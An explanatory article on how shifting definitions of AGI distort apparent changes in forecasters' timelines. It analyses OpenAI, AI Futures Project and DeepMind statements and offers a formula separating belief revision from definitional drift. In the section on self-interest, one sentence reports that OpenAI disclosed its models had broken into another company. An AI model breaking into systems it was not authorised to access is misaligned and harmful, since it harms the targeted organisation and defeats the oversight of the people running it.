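# Changed definitions of AGI and apparent changes in individual timeline forecasts

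## What an AGI date states and the ways it can move

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI of roughly human breadth and ability. Researchers adopted the term in the early 2000s to distinguish the systems they hoped to build from "narrow" AI, programs that each do one thing, such as filtering spam or reading zip codes. Researchers, heads of AI companies and forecasters give dates for AGI's arrival, although there is still no agreed threshold at which a system counts as AGI.

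An AGI date is all or part of a timeline estimate, which is a person's probability distribution for when a stated AI event will happen, or a single date that summarizes that distribution. Someone who once said 2030 and now says 2036 may expect slower progress than before, as readers would naturally assume, or may now be using "AGI" for a more demanding event, with hardly any change in their view of the pace of AI.

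### The parts of a timeline estimate

A complete estimate includes an event, a probability, a date and any conditions the person assumes. One forecast from November 2026 comes close to including all four. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The event is defined as the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI, which an outsider could check at least roughly. Only the probability is imprecise, since "likely" covers anything above one half.

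Most public statements of an AGI date leave out the probability, the definition of AGI, or both. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, has a table of AGI timelines in which Elon Musk's entry is "By end of 2026", with no probability. The entry for Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is that 2027 is "strikingly plausible", which could mean 20% or 60%. The table gives about 50% by 2030 for Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, about 28% by 2030 for the forecasting group Samotsvety, and 50% by 2040 for a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It has no column for what each forecast counts as AGI. According to a note below the table, definitions vary enough to make the comparison approximate, but the post then reports that expert medians have fallen from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. In the table, 2033 is the figure for members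 of the forecasting site Metaculus, while the figure for the surveyed researchers is 2040, so the two medians may come from different groups of people as well as rest on different definitions. In *AGI considered harmful*, Milan complained that everyone now says AGI is a poorly specified concept and then goes on to discuss AGI timelines.

An AGI date depends on the probability attached to it as well as on the event, so one belief can yield many dates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in 2021 Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, roughly shared the researcher Holden Karnofsky's estimate for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky gave it more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Someone with those views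 could give any of the three years as their date without contradicting themselves. Inferring a median from a single probability takes guesswork, because one probability does not fix the rest of the distribution. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo put 30% on human-level machine intelligence by 2040 when he answered a Metaculus question in 2018, and the group later read this as "maybe" a median of about 2070.

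Changing one word in the description of the event can move the estimated date by years. Anthony's (2020) Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, has had a pooled estimate of October 2027. A companion question with the same title but without the word "weakly" had an estimate of April 2033 in a copy that Longterm Wiki took in February 2026. The two estimates may come from different months, but that would explain little of the five-and-a-half-year gap.

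### Why the definitions came apart

For a long time, forecasters could leave AGI vaguely defined without doing much harm. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explained why in a 2026 essay. Definitions of AGI have always differed in their details. Some require AI to match human performance and others to exceed it. Some cover all tasks, some only cognitive tasks, and some only most cognitive tasks. OpenAI has used a definition based on economically valuable work, while the researcher François Chollet's is based on learning new skills efficiently. But many people pictured AI progressing from mouse to chimpanzee to human, or from preschooler to PhD graduate. On such a path, AI would reach human level in all respects at about the same time, so it would meet all the definitions at nearly the same date.

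AI capabilities turned out to be jagged, far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. In *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick traces the word to 2023, when he and his co-authors coined "jagged frontier" for the way AI did some work very well and other work very badly, with little relation to how hard people find it. If abilities arrive years apart, the definitions of AGI that rest on them may also be met years apart. Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud. Pointing at the cloud was enough from far off, but the best systems are now inside it, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. She notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

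*The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a LessWrong post responding to her, adds a reason why so few people anticipated this. The abilities behind the various definitions go together in humans, so the definitions look equivalent, but those abilities are easier to separate in AI than most people expected. The post argues that human abilities are uneven too, but people don't notice because they take their own profile as the baseline.

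The events of September 2026 fit Toner's account. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article from the same month, Musser found researchers who disagreed about much more than Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, so he can call a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow and the early language models barely articulate but general. Joscha Bach,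 who like Ben Goertzel was in the field before the companies took up the term, thinks that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet. Goertzel finds that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. Forecasts from Agüera y Arcas and Bach would differ by years even if they agreed on every future benchmark result.

Astra's scores also look jagged. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when the test setup preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7% in the standard setup. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. But percentages from different tests have no common scale, and 41% on a hard test may be better than most people could do.

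Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a way to avoid this problem in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They take a model's score on each task, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap the result, for instance at three standard deviations either way, so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't outweigh the rest. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these capped scores across tasks. A model that is equally good, or equally bad, at everything scores zero.

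The worked example has only two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 above average in mathematics and 0.47 above in visual puzzles, for an index of 0.91. If one person had defined AGI as better than the human average at competition mathematics, and another as better than average at both tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have met only the first definition and Gemini 3 Pro would have met both.

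The example shows that jagged abilities don't necessarily put the dates for two definitions far apart. The time between them depends on how far the weaker ability lags and how fast it is catching up, and here it caught up within one model generation. Two tasks are weak evidence, though, and the same researchers expect jaggedness to endure. They allow that it may be an artifact of the present stage, which a sufficiently advanced system would remove by teaching itself whatever it lacked. Toner also expects jaggedness to last, and had already told an audience expecting very powerful AI soon, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, that capabilities should stay extremely uneven.

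They also disagree with Toner about the word "AGI". She would drop it, while they would keep it for the minimum level a system reaches across all abilities, its "floor", and measure the spikes above that level separately. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd likewise thought early in 2026 that the term still had a usual meaning: AI more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. He went through four prominent definitions and concluded that AI had met none of them. On one, a list of ten cognitive abilities with 100% as the human level, GPT-5 had scored 57%, near human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics and far below it in memory and speed. This is a fair objection to the idea that the term means nothing, but it is less useful for comparing dates, because AI could meet two of these definitions years apart. Todd thinks that AI could automate AI research before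 it can do most other jobs, and he too recommends naming the milestone. Morris and colleagues go further and suggest that jagged systems could transform society long before any system has a human-level floor. The date for "AI that changes the world" could then be much earlier than the date for "AI that can do everything a person can".

### How a date can move while the belief stays put

A change in the event being forecast is the most important way a reported date can move without anyone changing their mind, and it can be quite innocent. The AI Futures Project led its April 2026 update with the Automated Coder (AC), AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its November 2026 update led with the Superhuman AI Researcher. The headline dates were mid-2028 for Kokotajlo in April and 2027 for the whole group in November, but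 the first is a date for automated coding and the second is for automated research. The like-for-like comparison for the November date is Kokotajlo's own August forecast of a 50% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

A person can also change which number they report from their distribution. The mode is the most likely date, and the median is the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. Suppose someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 5% to 2030, and spreads the remaining half thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, and the median is the end of 2030. Distributions for AI events tend to have a similar long tail of late dates, so a switch from mode to median usually looks like a delay. Several newspapers reported such a delay when they compared the most likely year from *AI 2027* with later medians.

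Changes in a forecast's conditions are harder to notice because people often leave the conditions unstated. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) announced in August that their forecasts would from then on assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. They admitted that they had not been clear about this before. Their supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of them had been assuming there would be none. The new condition excludes futures in which governments slow AI, so it should bring the date forward for any forecaster who had been counting those futures and make no difference for the others. The same update reported slightly shorter timelines. It is hard to say how much of that change came from the new condition, and the group also gave other reasons for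 it.

An AGI date also depends on whether unreleased systems count. The Metaculus titles include the words "publicly announced", so a system that a company keeps to itself would not settle either Metaculus question. A researcher inside that company may have the internal system in mind. The AI Futures Project lists February 24, 2026 as the internal deployment date for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and April 7, six weeks later, as its public date. That gap is small compared with the other shifts here, but it could grow if companies hold back their strongest systems for longer. The distinction between internal and public systems already matters for claims about particular models. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness, a famous problem about fluid flow. According to OpenAI's account, relayed by AGI Society, an internal model more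 capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra formalized and verified it.

Finally, a date may come from a mathematical model rather than from the judgment of the person who built it. When *AI 2027* came out, the group's timelines model gave December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than AC, while Lifland's own median was 2030. He distrusted the model because of factors it could not account for, such as its own possible errors, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Such corrections can make a date later or earlier. In January 2026, Lifland placed AC about a year and a half later than his model did, and expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier. The model itself can also give two different dates, because setting every parameter to its median value can produce a date well away from the median of many simulated runs.

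### Separating definitional drift from belief revision

The median date that a person forecasts at time t for event D is m(t, D). Belief revision is a change in this median while the event stays the same. Between times t1 and t2, it equals m(t2, D) − m(t1, D). Definitional drift is a change in the event that the person's date refers to, from A to B, whether or not the person announces it. A and B are different events if one could happen before the other. At time t, switching from A to B moves the date by m(t, B) − m(t, A).

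Conditions count as part of the event here, so "AC by the end of 2028" and "AC by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development" need separate medians. The notation also does not capture some changes of belief. A person who comes to think that AI will arrive either very soon or very late may have the same median as before, even though their belief has changed, perhaps drastically.

Now suppose that the person reports a date for A at t1 and a date for B at t2. An observer sees only the difference, m(t2, B) − m(t1, A). Adding and subtracting m(t2, A), the later median for the old event, gives

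m(t2, B) − m(t1, A) = [m(t2, A) − m(t1, A)] + [m(t2, B) − m(t2, A)]

The first bracket is the change in belief about A. The second is the effect of changing the definition, measured at the later time. If the first report gave a mode and the second a median, the equation needs a third bracket in front of these two, m(t1, A) minus the mode at t1, and both sides then measure the change from that mode.

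Take a person with these medians:

| | Median held at t1 | Median held at t2 |
|---|---|---|
| Event A | 2030 | 2031 |
| Event B | 2033 | 2036 |

The forecaster tells an interviewer "2030" at t1, using definition A, and "2036" at t2, using definition B. The reported date has moved six years later. By the formula, one of those years is a revision of the forecast, because the date under A moved from 2030 to 2031. The other five come from the change of definition, because at t2 the forecaster expects AGI five years later under B than under A.

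The formula could also go through the other corner of the table, with the definition changing first. Switching to definition B at t1 moves the date from 2030 to 2033, and the passage of time then moves the date for B from 2033 to 2036. This order attributes three years to the change of definition and three to revision. The total is the same and the arithmetic is equally sound, so the facts about this person do not determine a unique split.

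The first split measures how far the date would have moved if the person had stuck with A, and the second measures how far it would have moved if they had meant B all along. The results differ by two years because the gap between A and B grew from three years to five. When both medians move by the same amount, the order makes no difference. When the gap changes, the person has also revised their belief about how long it takes to get from A to B, and this change counts as definition in the first split and as revision in the second. Averaging the two splits gives two years of revision and four of definition, but this is only a reasonable convention.

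Either split requires a date that the interviewer never heard, which is the one the person would have given for A at t2 or for B at t1. The same person must therefore have dated both events at one of those times, or at both times to calculate both splits. Another forecaster's gap between the events is not a substitute, because gaps can differ widely. In January 2026 Kokotajlo forecast AC for late 2029 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, for December 2030, about a year later. Lifland, who works on the same model with the same definitions, forecast them for early 2032 and January 2035, about three years apart. Using Lifland's gap for Kokotajlo would roughly triple the estimated effect of the definition.

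Even without a second date, we can sometimes tell which way a change of definition moves a forecast. If event B cannot happen before event A, then B is no more likely than A to have happened by any given year, so the median date for B cannot be earlier than the median for A. Changing the definition of AGI from A to a strictly harder event B therefore cannot by itself make the forecast earlier. This reasoning doesn't apply to events that could happen in either order because AI capabilities are uneven, such as a transformed economy and a system with no weak spots.

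The two brackets can also cancel, leaving the date unchanged even though both the event and the forecaster's view have changed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains figures that come close to this. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, after faster progress in AI coding than he had expected. His median for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029. Kokotajlo kept the two events separate. But if a journalist had asked him for an "AGI" date both times and received the AC figure in January and the TED-AI figure in April, both answers would have been 2029. The journalist might have concluded that his forecast had not changed, when he had moved each event about a year and a half earlier and the switch to the harder definition had added back about a year.

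## Altman, OpenAI and AGI as economically valuable work

In its 2018 charter, a short statement of principles still on its website, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two people could apply this definition honestly and get dates for AGI many years apart, even though it looks easier to check than "human-level AI" because governments already collect statistics on work. The definition has had little visible influence on what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, have recently said about AGI.

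### What counts as most work

"Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages, and whether AGI has arrived can depend on which is meant. Suppose an economy has four office workers earning $150,000 each and six manual workers earning $50,000 each, and AI outperforms people at 90% of the office work and none of the manual work. By hours, AI is better at only 36% of the economy's work. By wages, it is better at 60%, because the office workers earn two thirds of the total. If a job counts only when AI can do all of it, the figure is zero.

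The total also changes as AI improves. Work that AI does cheaply falls in price and makes up a smaller share of the economy, while people move into work AI can't yet do. The threshold for "most" could therefore keep moving further away if it is measured against the current economy, but not if it is measured against a fixed list of the work people did in 2018. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney mainly objects that economic value is a poor measure of intelligence, but she also says that what counts as economically valuable depends on labor markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. A change in the labor market could therefore move the date of AGI.

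Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, describes OpenAI's definition of AGI as a system that can do all economically valuable work as well as humans or better. Changing "most" to "all" makes the definition far harder to meet, while changing "outperform" to "as well as" makes it slightly easier.

Whether physical work counts probably makes the biggest difference. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled that in the company's early years AGI meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at human level or better. He said the first concession people now make is to exclude physical work and consider only digital knowledge work. He didn't know how much of the economy that leaves, but guessed 10% to 20%.

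In a more careful 2020 estimate of something similar, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs pay 46% of all wages. This is only a proxy for knowledge work, since many other jobs include some time at a computer. On these figures, dropping physical work from the definition removes 63% of jobs and 54% of wages. An AI that could do every remote job and nothing else would fall short of "most" work by either measure if physical work counted. If it didn't, an AI would have to outperform people at just over half of the remaining work, which is about 19% of all jobs or 23% of all wages. On Karpathy's guess, the threshold would be 5% to 10% of the economy.

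The charter has no exemption for physical work, but Altman seems to assume one. In July 2026 he said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that AGI was "very close" and that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a summary on a Chinese business news site, he also said that robots were two to three years away from a popular breakthrough like the one ChatGPT was for chatbots. These views are hard to reconcile if AGI has to do a large share of the world's physical work.

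That leaves the question of whether AI must do the work or only be able to. "Outperform" suggests ability, since a system could be better than most accountants before any firm had bought it. TechYes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* quotes Brockman as saying that AI models are "smart and capable" but "not fully connected to the world", and that society is still working out how to integrate them. If ability is enough, models like these could count as AGI while most employers ignored them. Requiring use would make the arrival of AGI depend on managers, regulators and office software as well.

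### Altman's dates in 2024 and 2025

*AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman told a Y Combinator interviewer in late 2024 that AGI might come in 2025. At the New York Times DealBook Summit on December 4, 2024, he was less specific, guessing that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and "matter much less". He said the world would go on mostly as before, with a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence, which usually means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Heath, who reported the remarks for *The Verge*, thought Altman was trying to lower expectations. Nearly two years earlier, OpenAI had said that AGI could "elevate humanity".

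The DealBook remarks don't fit the charter's definition if AGI has to be in actual use, because a world in which AI does most economically valuable work would not go on mostly as before. Altman may have meant that AI would be able to do the work but would be adopted slowly, or he may have been thinking of a smaller event. Either way, he now attributed to superintelligence the effects that OpenAI had once expected from AGI. He gave no year, so it is impossible to tell whether his expectations about the pace of AI had also changed.

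Altman was more definite in January 2025, when he wrote in a blog post that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Futurism questioned which tradition he meant, since OpenAI had the charter's definition but Altman had also called AGI a "magic intelligence in the sky". In a Bloomberg interview that month, he called AGI a "sloppy" term but, according to Longterm Wiki, thought it might arrive during the US presidential term that ends in January 2029. His rough test was whether AI could do what very skilled people in important jobs can do. This sets a higher standard than the charter for each job, but it could cover far fewer jobs. The event he was forecasting had therefore changed, but the date had not clearly moved, because an arrival in 2025 would also fall within that presidential term.

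In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". He said that people and companies defined it differently, and that one definition, AI doing a significant amount of the world's work, was a problem because work keeps changing. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to OpenAI's charter. Altman didn't replace the January date or test, so people who still quoted "within Trump's term" were citing a forecast of AGI, a concept he no longer found very useful.

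Goldman connects this retreat to GPT-5, which many people had expected to be a breakthrough but found to be an incremental improvement. If she is right, Altman may also have come to expect slower progress, but his next forecast gives little sign of it. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there weren't extraordinarily capable models that could do things people can't. That date is about a year later than "within Trump's term", but "very surprised" implies a much higher probability than he had given for AGI in January, and doing things that no person can do is a different test from matching skilled workers. He could therefore have made both statements without changing his views.

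An old forecast can also look like a new one. *Fortune* published *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) in June 2026. The article opens by presenting the *Die Welt* remarks as possibly Altman's boldest prediction yet, but according to a note at the end, a version of it had appeared the previous September.

On the *Big Technology Podcast* in December 2025, Altman suggested that AGI had already arrived. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes his proposal that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far. He said "we never defined that", although OpenAI's charter had contained a definition for seven years. He wanted to move on to superintelligence, which he proposed defining as a system that could do a better job than any person, even one with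 help from AI, as president of the United States or as head of a major company or very large laboratory.

The simplest explanation for Altman's move from "probably by January 2029" to "already" in eleven months is that he had adopted a less demanding definition of AGI and given the harder goal another name. A dramatic revision towards faster progress is unlikely. In September, he had told *Die Welt* that he could easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's present tasks "in the not very distant future", so he probably didn't believe three months later that AI was already doing most of the work. He might have believed that AI was able to do it, but he didn't argue this.

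Altman has also used "superintelligence" in more than one sense. In September 2025, he said that within a couple of years AI might make scientific discoveries that people couldn't make on their own, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. A system could make such discoveries without being able to do a president's job well. If Altman gives a later date for superintelligence, readers will need to know which of these two abilities he means.

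### Built, very close, and by the end of the year

In February 2026 Altman told *Forbes* that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI, or was very close to it. He later said he hadn't meant this literally, which put AGI back in the future, though he said nothing in the correction about the pace of AI.

By July, Altman was saying on *Invest Like the Best* that AGI was "very close". In an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on July 25, he also said, "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as the point at which the technology can improve itself, leading to rapid progress that may be hard to control. People usually expect this to follow AGI, so Altman appeared to have reversed the order. The two remarks are compatible if he meant only that AI was speeding up its own development, which it could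 do before it could do most other jobs, but that is a much weaker claim than most listeners would have understood.

Altman gave his most precise date in interviews for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), which *TIME* published on August 26. He expected OpenAI to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026. The deadline is clear, but meeting it depends on whether Altman chooses to call a system AGI, and the public may not see that system. The date also puts AGI about a year later than his December proposal did. Going by his other statements, he had not become more pessimistic about AI in the meantime, so the later date probably reflects a stricter use of the word. Within a few days of giving this deadline, and shortly before OpenAI's next big release, he told another podcast, *Sources*, that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

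### The Microsoft clause

For several years, OpenAI's use of the term "AGI" had legal consequences. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in the company, and its contract contained an AGI clause. Goldman writes that if OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had achieved AGI, the clause would restrict Microsoft's access to later technology. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would also end.

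The 2023 contract reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit, according to a report by *The Information* that the newsletter Tech Trenches cites by way of *TechCrunch*. Profit depends on costs, prices and competitors as well as on ability. A company could reach that threshold with a monopoly on a fairly narrow system, while a company whose AI could do any job might miss it because rivals sold the same thing at cost. A date for AGI under the contract could therefore be years earlier or later than a date under the charter, and an outsider could infer little about one from the other.

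Under the clause, an early declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI from payments and obligations, so Microsoft had reason to want a late declaration or none. In August 2025 Goldman reported that Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal. She also cites a *Wired* report about a dispute inside OpenAI over whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress could complicate a later declaration of AGI. If that report is right, people at OpenAI saw that a public measure could limit what the company could claim.

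In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. On April 27, 2026 they took AGI out of the payment terms. Under the new deal, OpenAI's payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Tech Trenches counts 129 days from that change to September 3, when Brockman welcomed the "AGI era", and finds the sequence suspicious but doesn't infer a motive. A declaration before April could have saved OpenAI a great deal of money, so a company that used the word purely for contractual gain had more reason to make the claim then. But the claim would also have needed the panel's approval and started a dispute with OpenAI's largest backer. After April, an executive could talk about AGI at a press briefing without affecting any payments, which explains why the claim had become easier to make but not whether Brockman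 believed it.

### Brockman and the launch of GPT-6 Astra

Brockman closed the September 3 briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally thought "we're there" but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI. He thought that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) takes this exchange from a report in *The New Stack* and concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term.

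Brockman's date had certainly moved. In the spring of 2026, as collected in Ground News' *GPT Reasoning Models Have "Line of Sight" to AGI*, he had said that he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and that OpenAI would reach AGI in the next couple of years. That forecast had since shortened to a few months. The percentage describes progress towards AGI, not a probability, so it gives no date by itself.

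Some of this could be a real change of belief. Before Astra, Brockman had complained that capable models lacked a connection to the world, and Astra's main new feature was computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software through the screen as a person does. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, said the company's internal tests showed a larger jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra than from the previous model to Sol. If Brockman had been waiting for AI that could use the same tools as an office worker, he could have kept the same idea of AGI and decided that Astra met it.

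The published results for computer use are less dramatic. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. Roughly halving the time matters for a business, but a gain of seven percentage points is small for the ability that was supposed to complete AGI.

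The launch also didn't include GDPval, the test closest to the charter. OpenAI had published it in September 2025 as a set of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches found no GDPval score in the Astra announcement or in the system card, the technical report on the model's abilities and risks. The newsletter concedes that a high score wouldn't have settled the matter, because GDPval consists of single tasks and most jobs involve months of connected work. It would still have been better evidence about economically valuable work than the puzzle and mathematics scores OpenAI published.

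Reporters and critics had to pick a definition. Franzen compared the launch with the charter. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) used another OpenAI definition, "generally smarter than humans". Johnson told Information Age that this definition doesn't specify which humans, smarter at what, or with which tools. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales compared Astra with all human cognitive abilities and promised to eat his hat if it couldn't be caught failing at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, but such failures don't count against Astra under the charter, which is about economically valuable work, because employers pay for very little that an eight-year-old can do.

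OpenAI gave no evidence that Astra met the charter's definition of AGI with physical work included. The case is stronger if the definition covers only computer work and requires only the ability to do it. Brockman didn't say which definition he meant, so it's unclear how much of his move from "a couple of years" to "we're there" came from new evidence and how much from a changed standard.

### Altman after the launch

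In October 2025, OpenAI set a more specific goal of having an "AI research intern" by September 2026. Altman announced at the company's developer conference on September 29 that it now had one (Constantin, 2026, *'We now have an AI research intern'*). OpenAI judged its own success, and "intern" is not an exact standard. But the goal named one kind of work and was met on time, which was not true of any of Altman's AGI dates.

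Altman went back to saying that there was no clear line for AGI. At a *Semafor* event in November, an interviewer asked whether OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better versions of itself. Altman replied that, as with AGI, nobody could say that it hadn't existed before and now suddenly did. A clip of this answer spread as an announcement that OpenAI had achieved AGI. *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026), a correction of the rumor by the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports that he went on to say that OpenAI was using AI to speed up its research but had "absolutely not" let AI design and improve its successors without human supervision. In this case Altman had changed neither his date nor his definition, and the apparent AGI date came from other people cutting his quotation short.

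Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that Altman said in early December that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. On a podcast released on December 6 by the investment firm a16z, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", although in July he had said that we were in it.

Taken literally, Altman's statements moved the singularity from the present into the future, even as he grew more impressed with AI. The rest of the December interview suggests that he had changed what he meant by the word. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as saying that he was not highly confident OpenAI could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) with nothing going wrong for people, and that he wanted limits on how fast and how far it could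 go. This treats full self-improvement as a step that OpenAI has yet to take, whereas in July he had probably been talking about the faster research that AI already made possible. Within five months, his use of "singularity" had followed the same pattern as his use of "AGI".

### Self-interest or continuous progress

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, thinks this vagueness serves OpenAI. When Altman said in 2025 that AGI wasn't a useful term, Tegmark told Goldman that saying so was a way to avoid regulation while the company kept building more powerful models. He compared it to a cocaine salesman saying it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. He suggested that OpenAI would find it smarter to discuss AGI in private with its investors.

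This is a plausible account of August 2025, but it fits 2026 less well. In July, Altman announced the singularity within days of disclosing that OpenAI's models had broken into another company, which would be unwise for a chief executive trying to escape regulators' attention. In December he said that governments would need to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Siegler suspects that OpenAI uses the term AGI when it helps to sell a product, which is almost the opposite of Tegmark's suspicion. Either motive could apply at different times, and an undefined term suits both. The public statements alone can't establish what Altman or Brockman intended.

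OpenAI's leaders have another explanation, that progress is continuous. Brockman told reporters at the Astra launch that he had once predicted a single big moment, but that AGI had instead come in bits and pieces. Altman made the same point with his phrase "long continuation" in 2024 and in his answer at the *Semafor* event. This explanation agrees with Toner's argument that definitions of AGI have diverged because of uneven abilities, and it is a good reason not to expect AGI to arrive on one obvious day. Brockman's remark is also a rare case of someone openly revising a belief about how, rather than when, AGI would come.

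People can set a threshold even when progress is continuous, as doctors do when they define a fever. OpenAI has already set thresholds for AI. It classified Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, which covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and it delayed the release for more safety testing. It could also set a threshold for economically valuable work by fixing a list of tasks and the percentage a model must complete, and reporting each new model's score.

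The charter contains a promise that depends on such a threshold. OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Whether that timeline estimate obliges OpenAI to do anything depends on what AGI means. If AGI "whooshed by" in 2025, it is too late to help a rival build it first, but if AGI must outperform people at most paid work, including physical work, the promise could still apply.

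## Legg, Hassabis and AGI as human-level generality

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the economic value of the work it can do. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory now called Google DeepMind, compare AI with the human mind instead. In December 2025 Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and a month later Hassabis said it was five to ten years away. Legg meant an AI that can do what people typically do, while Hassabis meant one that can do what Einstein, Mozart and Picasso did, so the gap of several years between their forecasts doesn't necessarily mean they disagreed.

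### Breadth and level

"Human-level generality" combines breadth, which is how many kinds of task a system can do, and level, which is how well it does them compared with people. Those people could be typical adults, experts or the best in the world.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-wrote with seven others, separates breadth of ability, which it calls "generality", from level of ability, which it calls "performance". It classes systems as narrow or general and grades them on six levels, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists as No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the thresholds. An Emerging general system is roughly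 as good as an unskilled person. A Competent one performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an Expert one at the 90th and a Virtuoso one at the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everybody.

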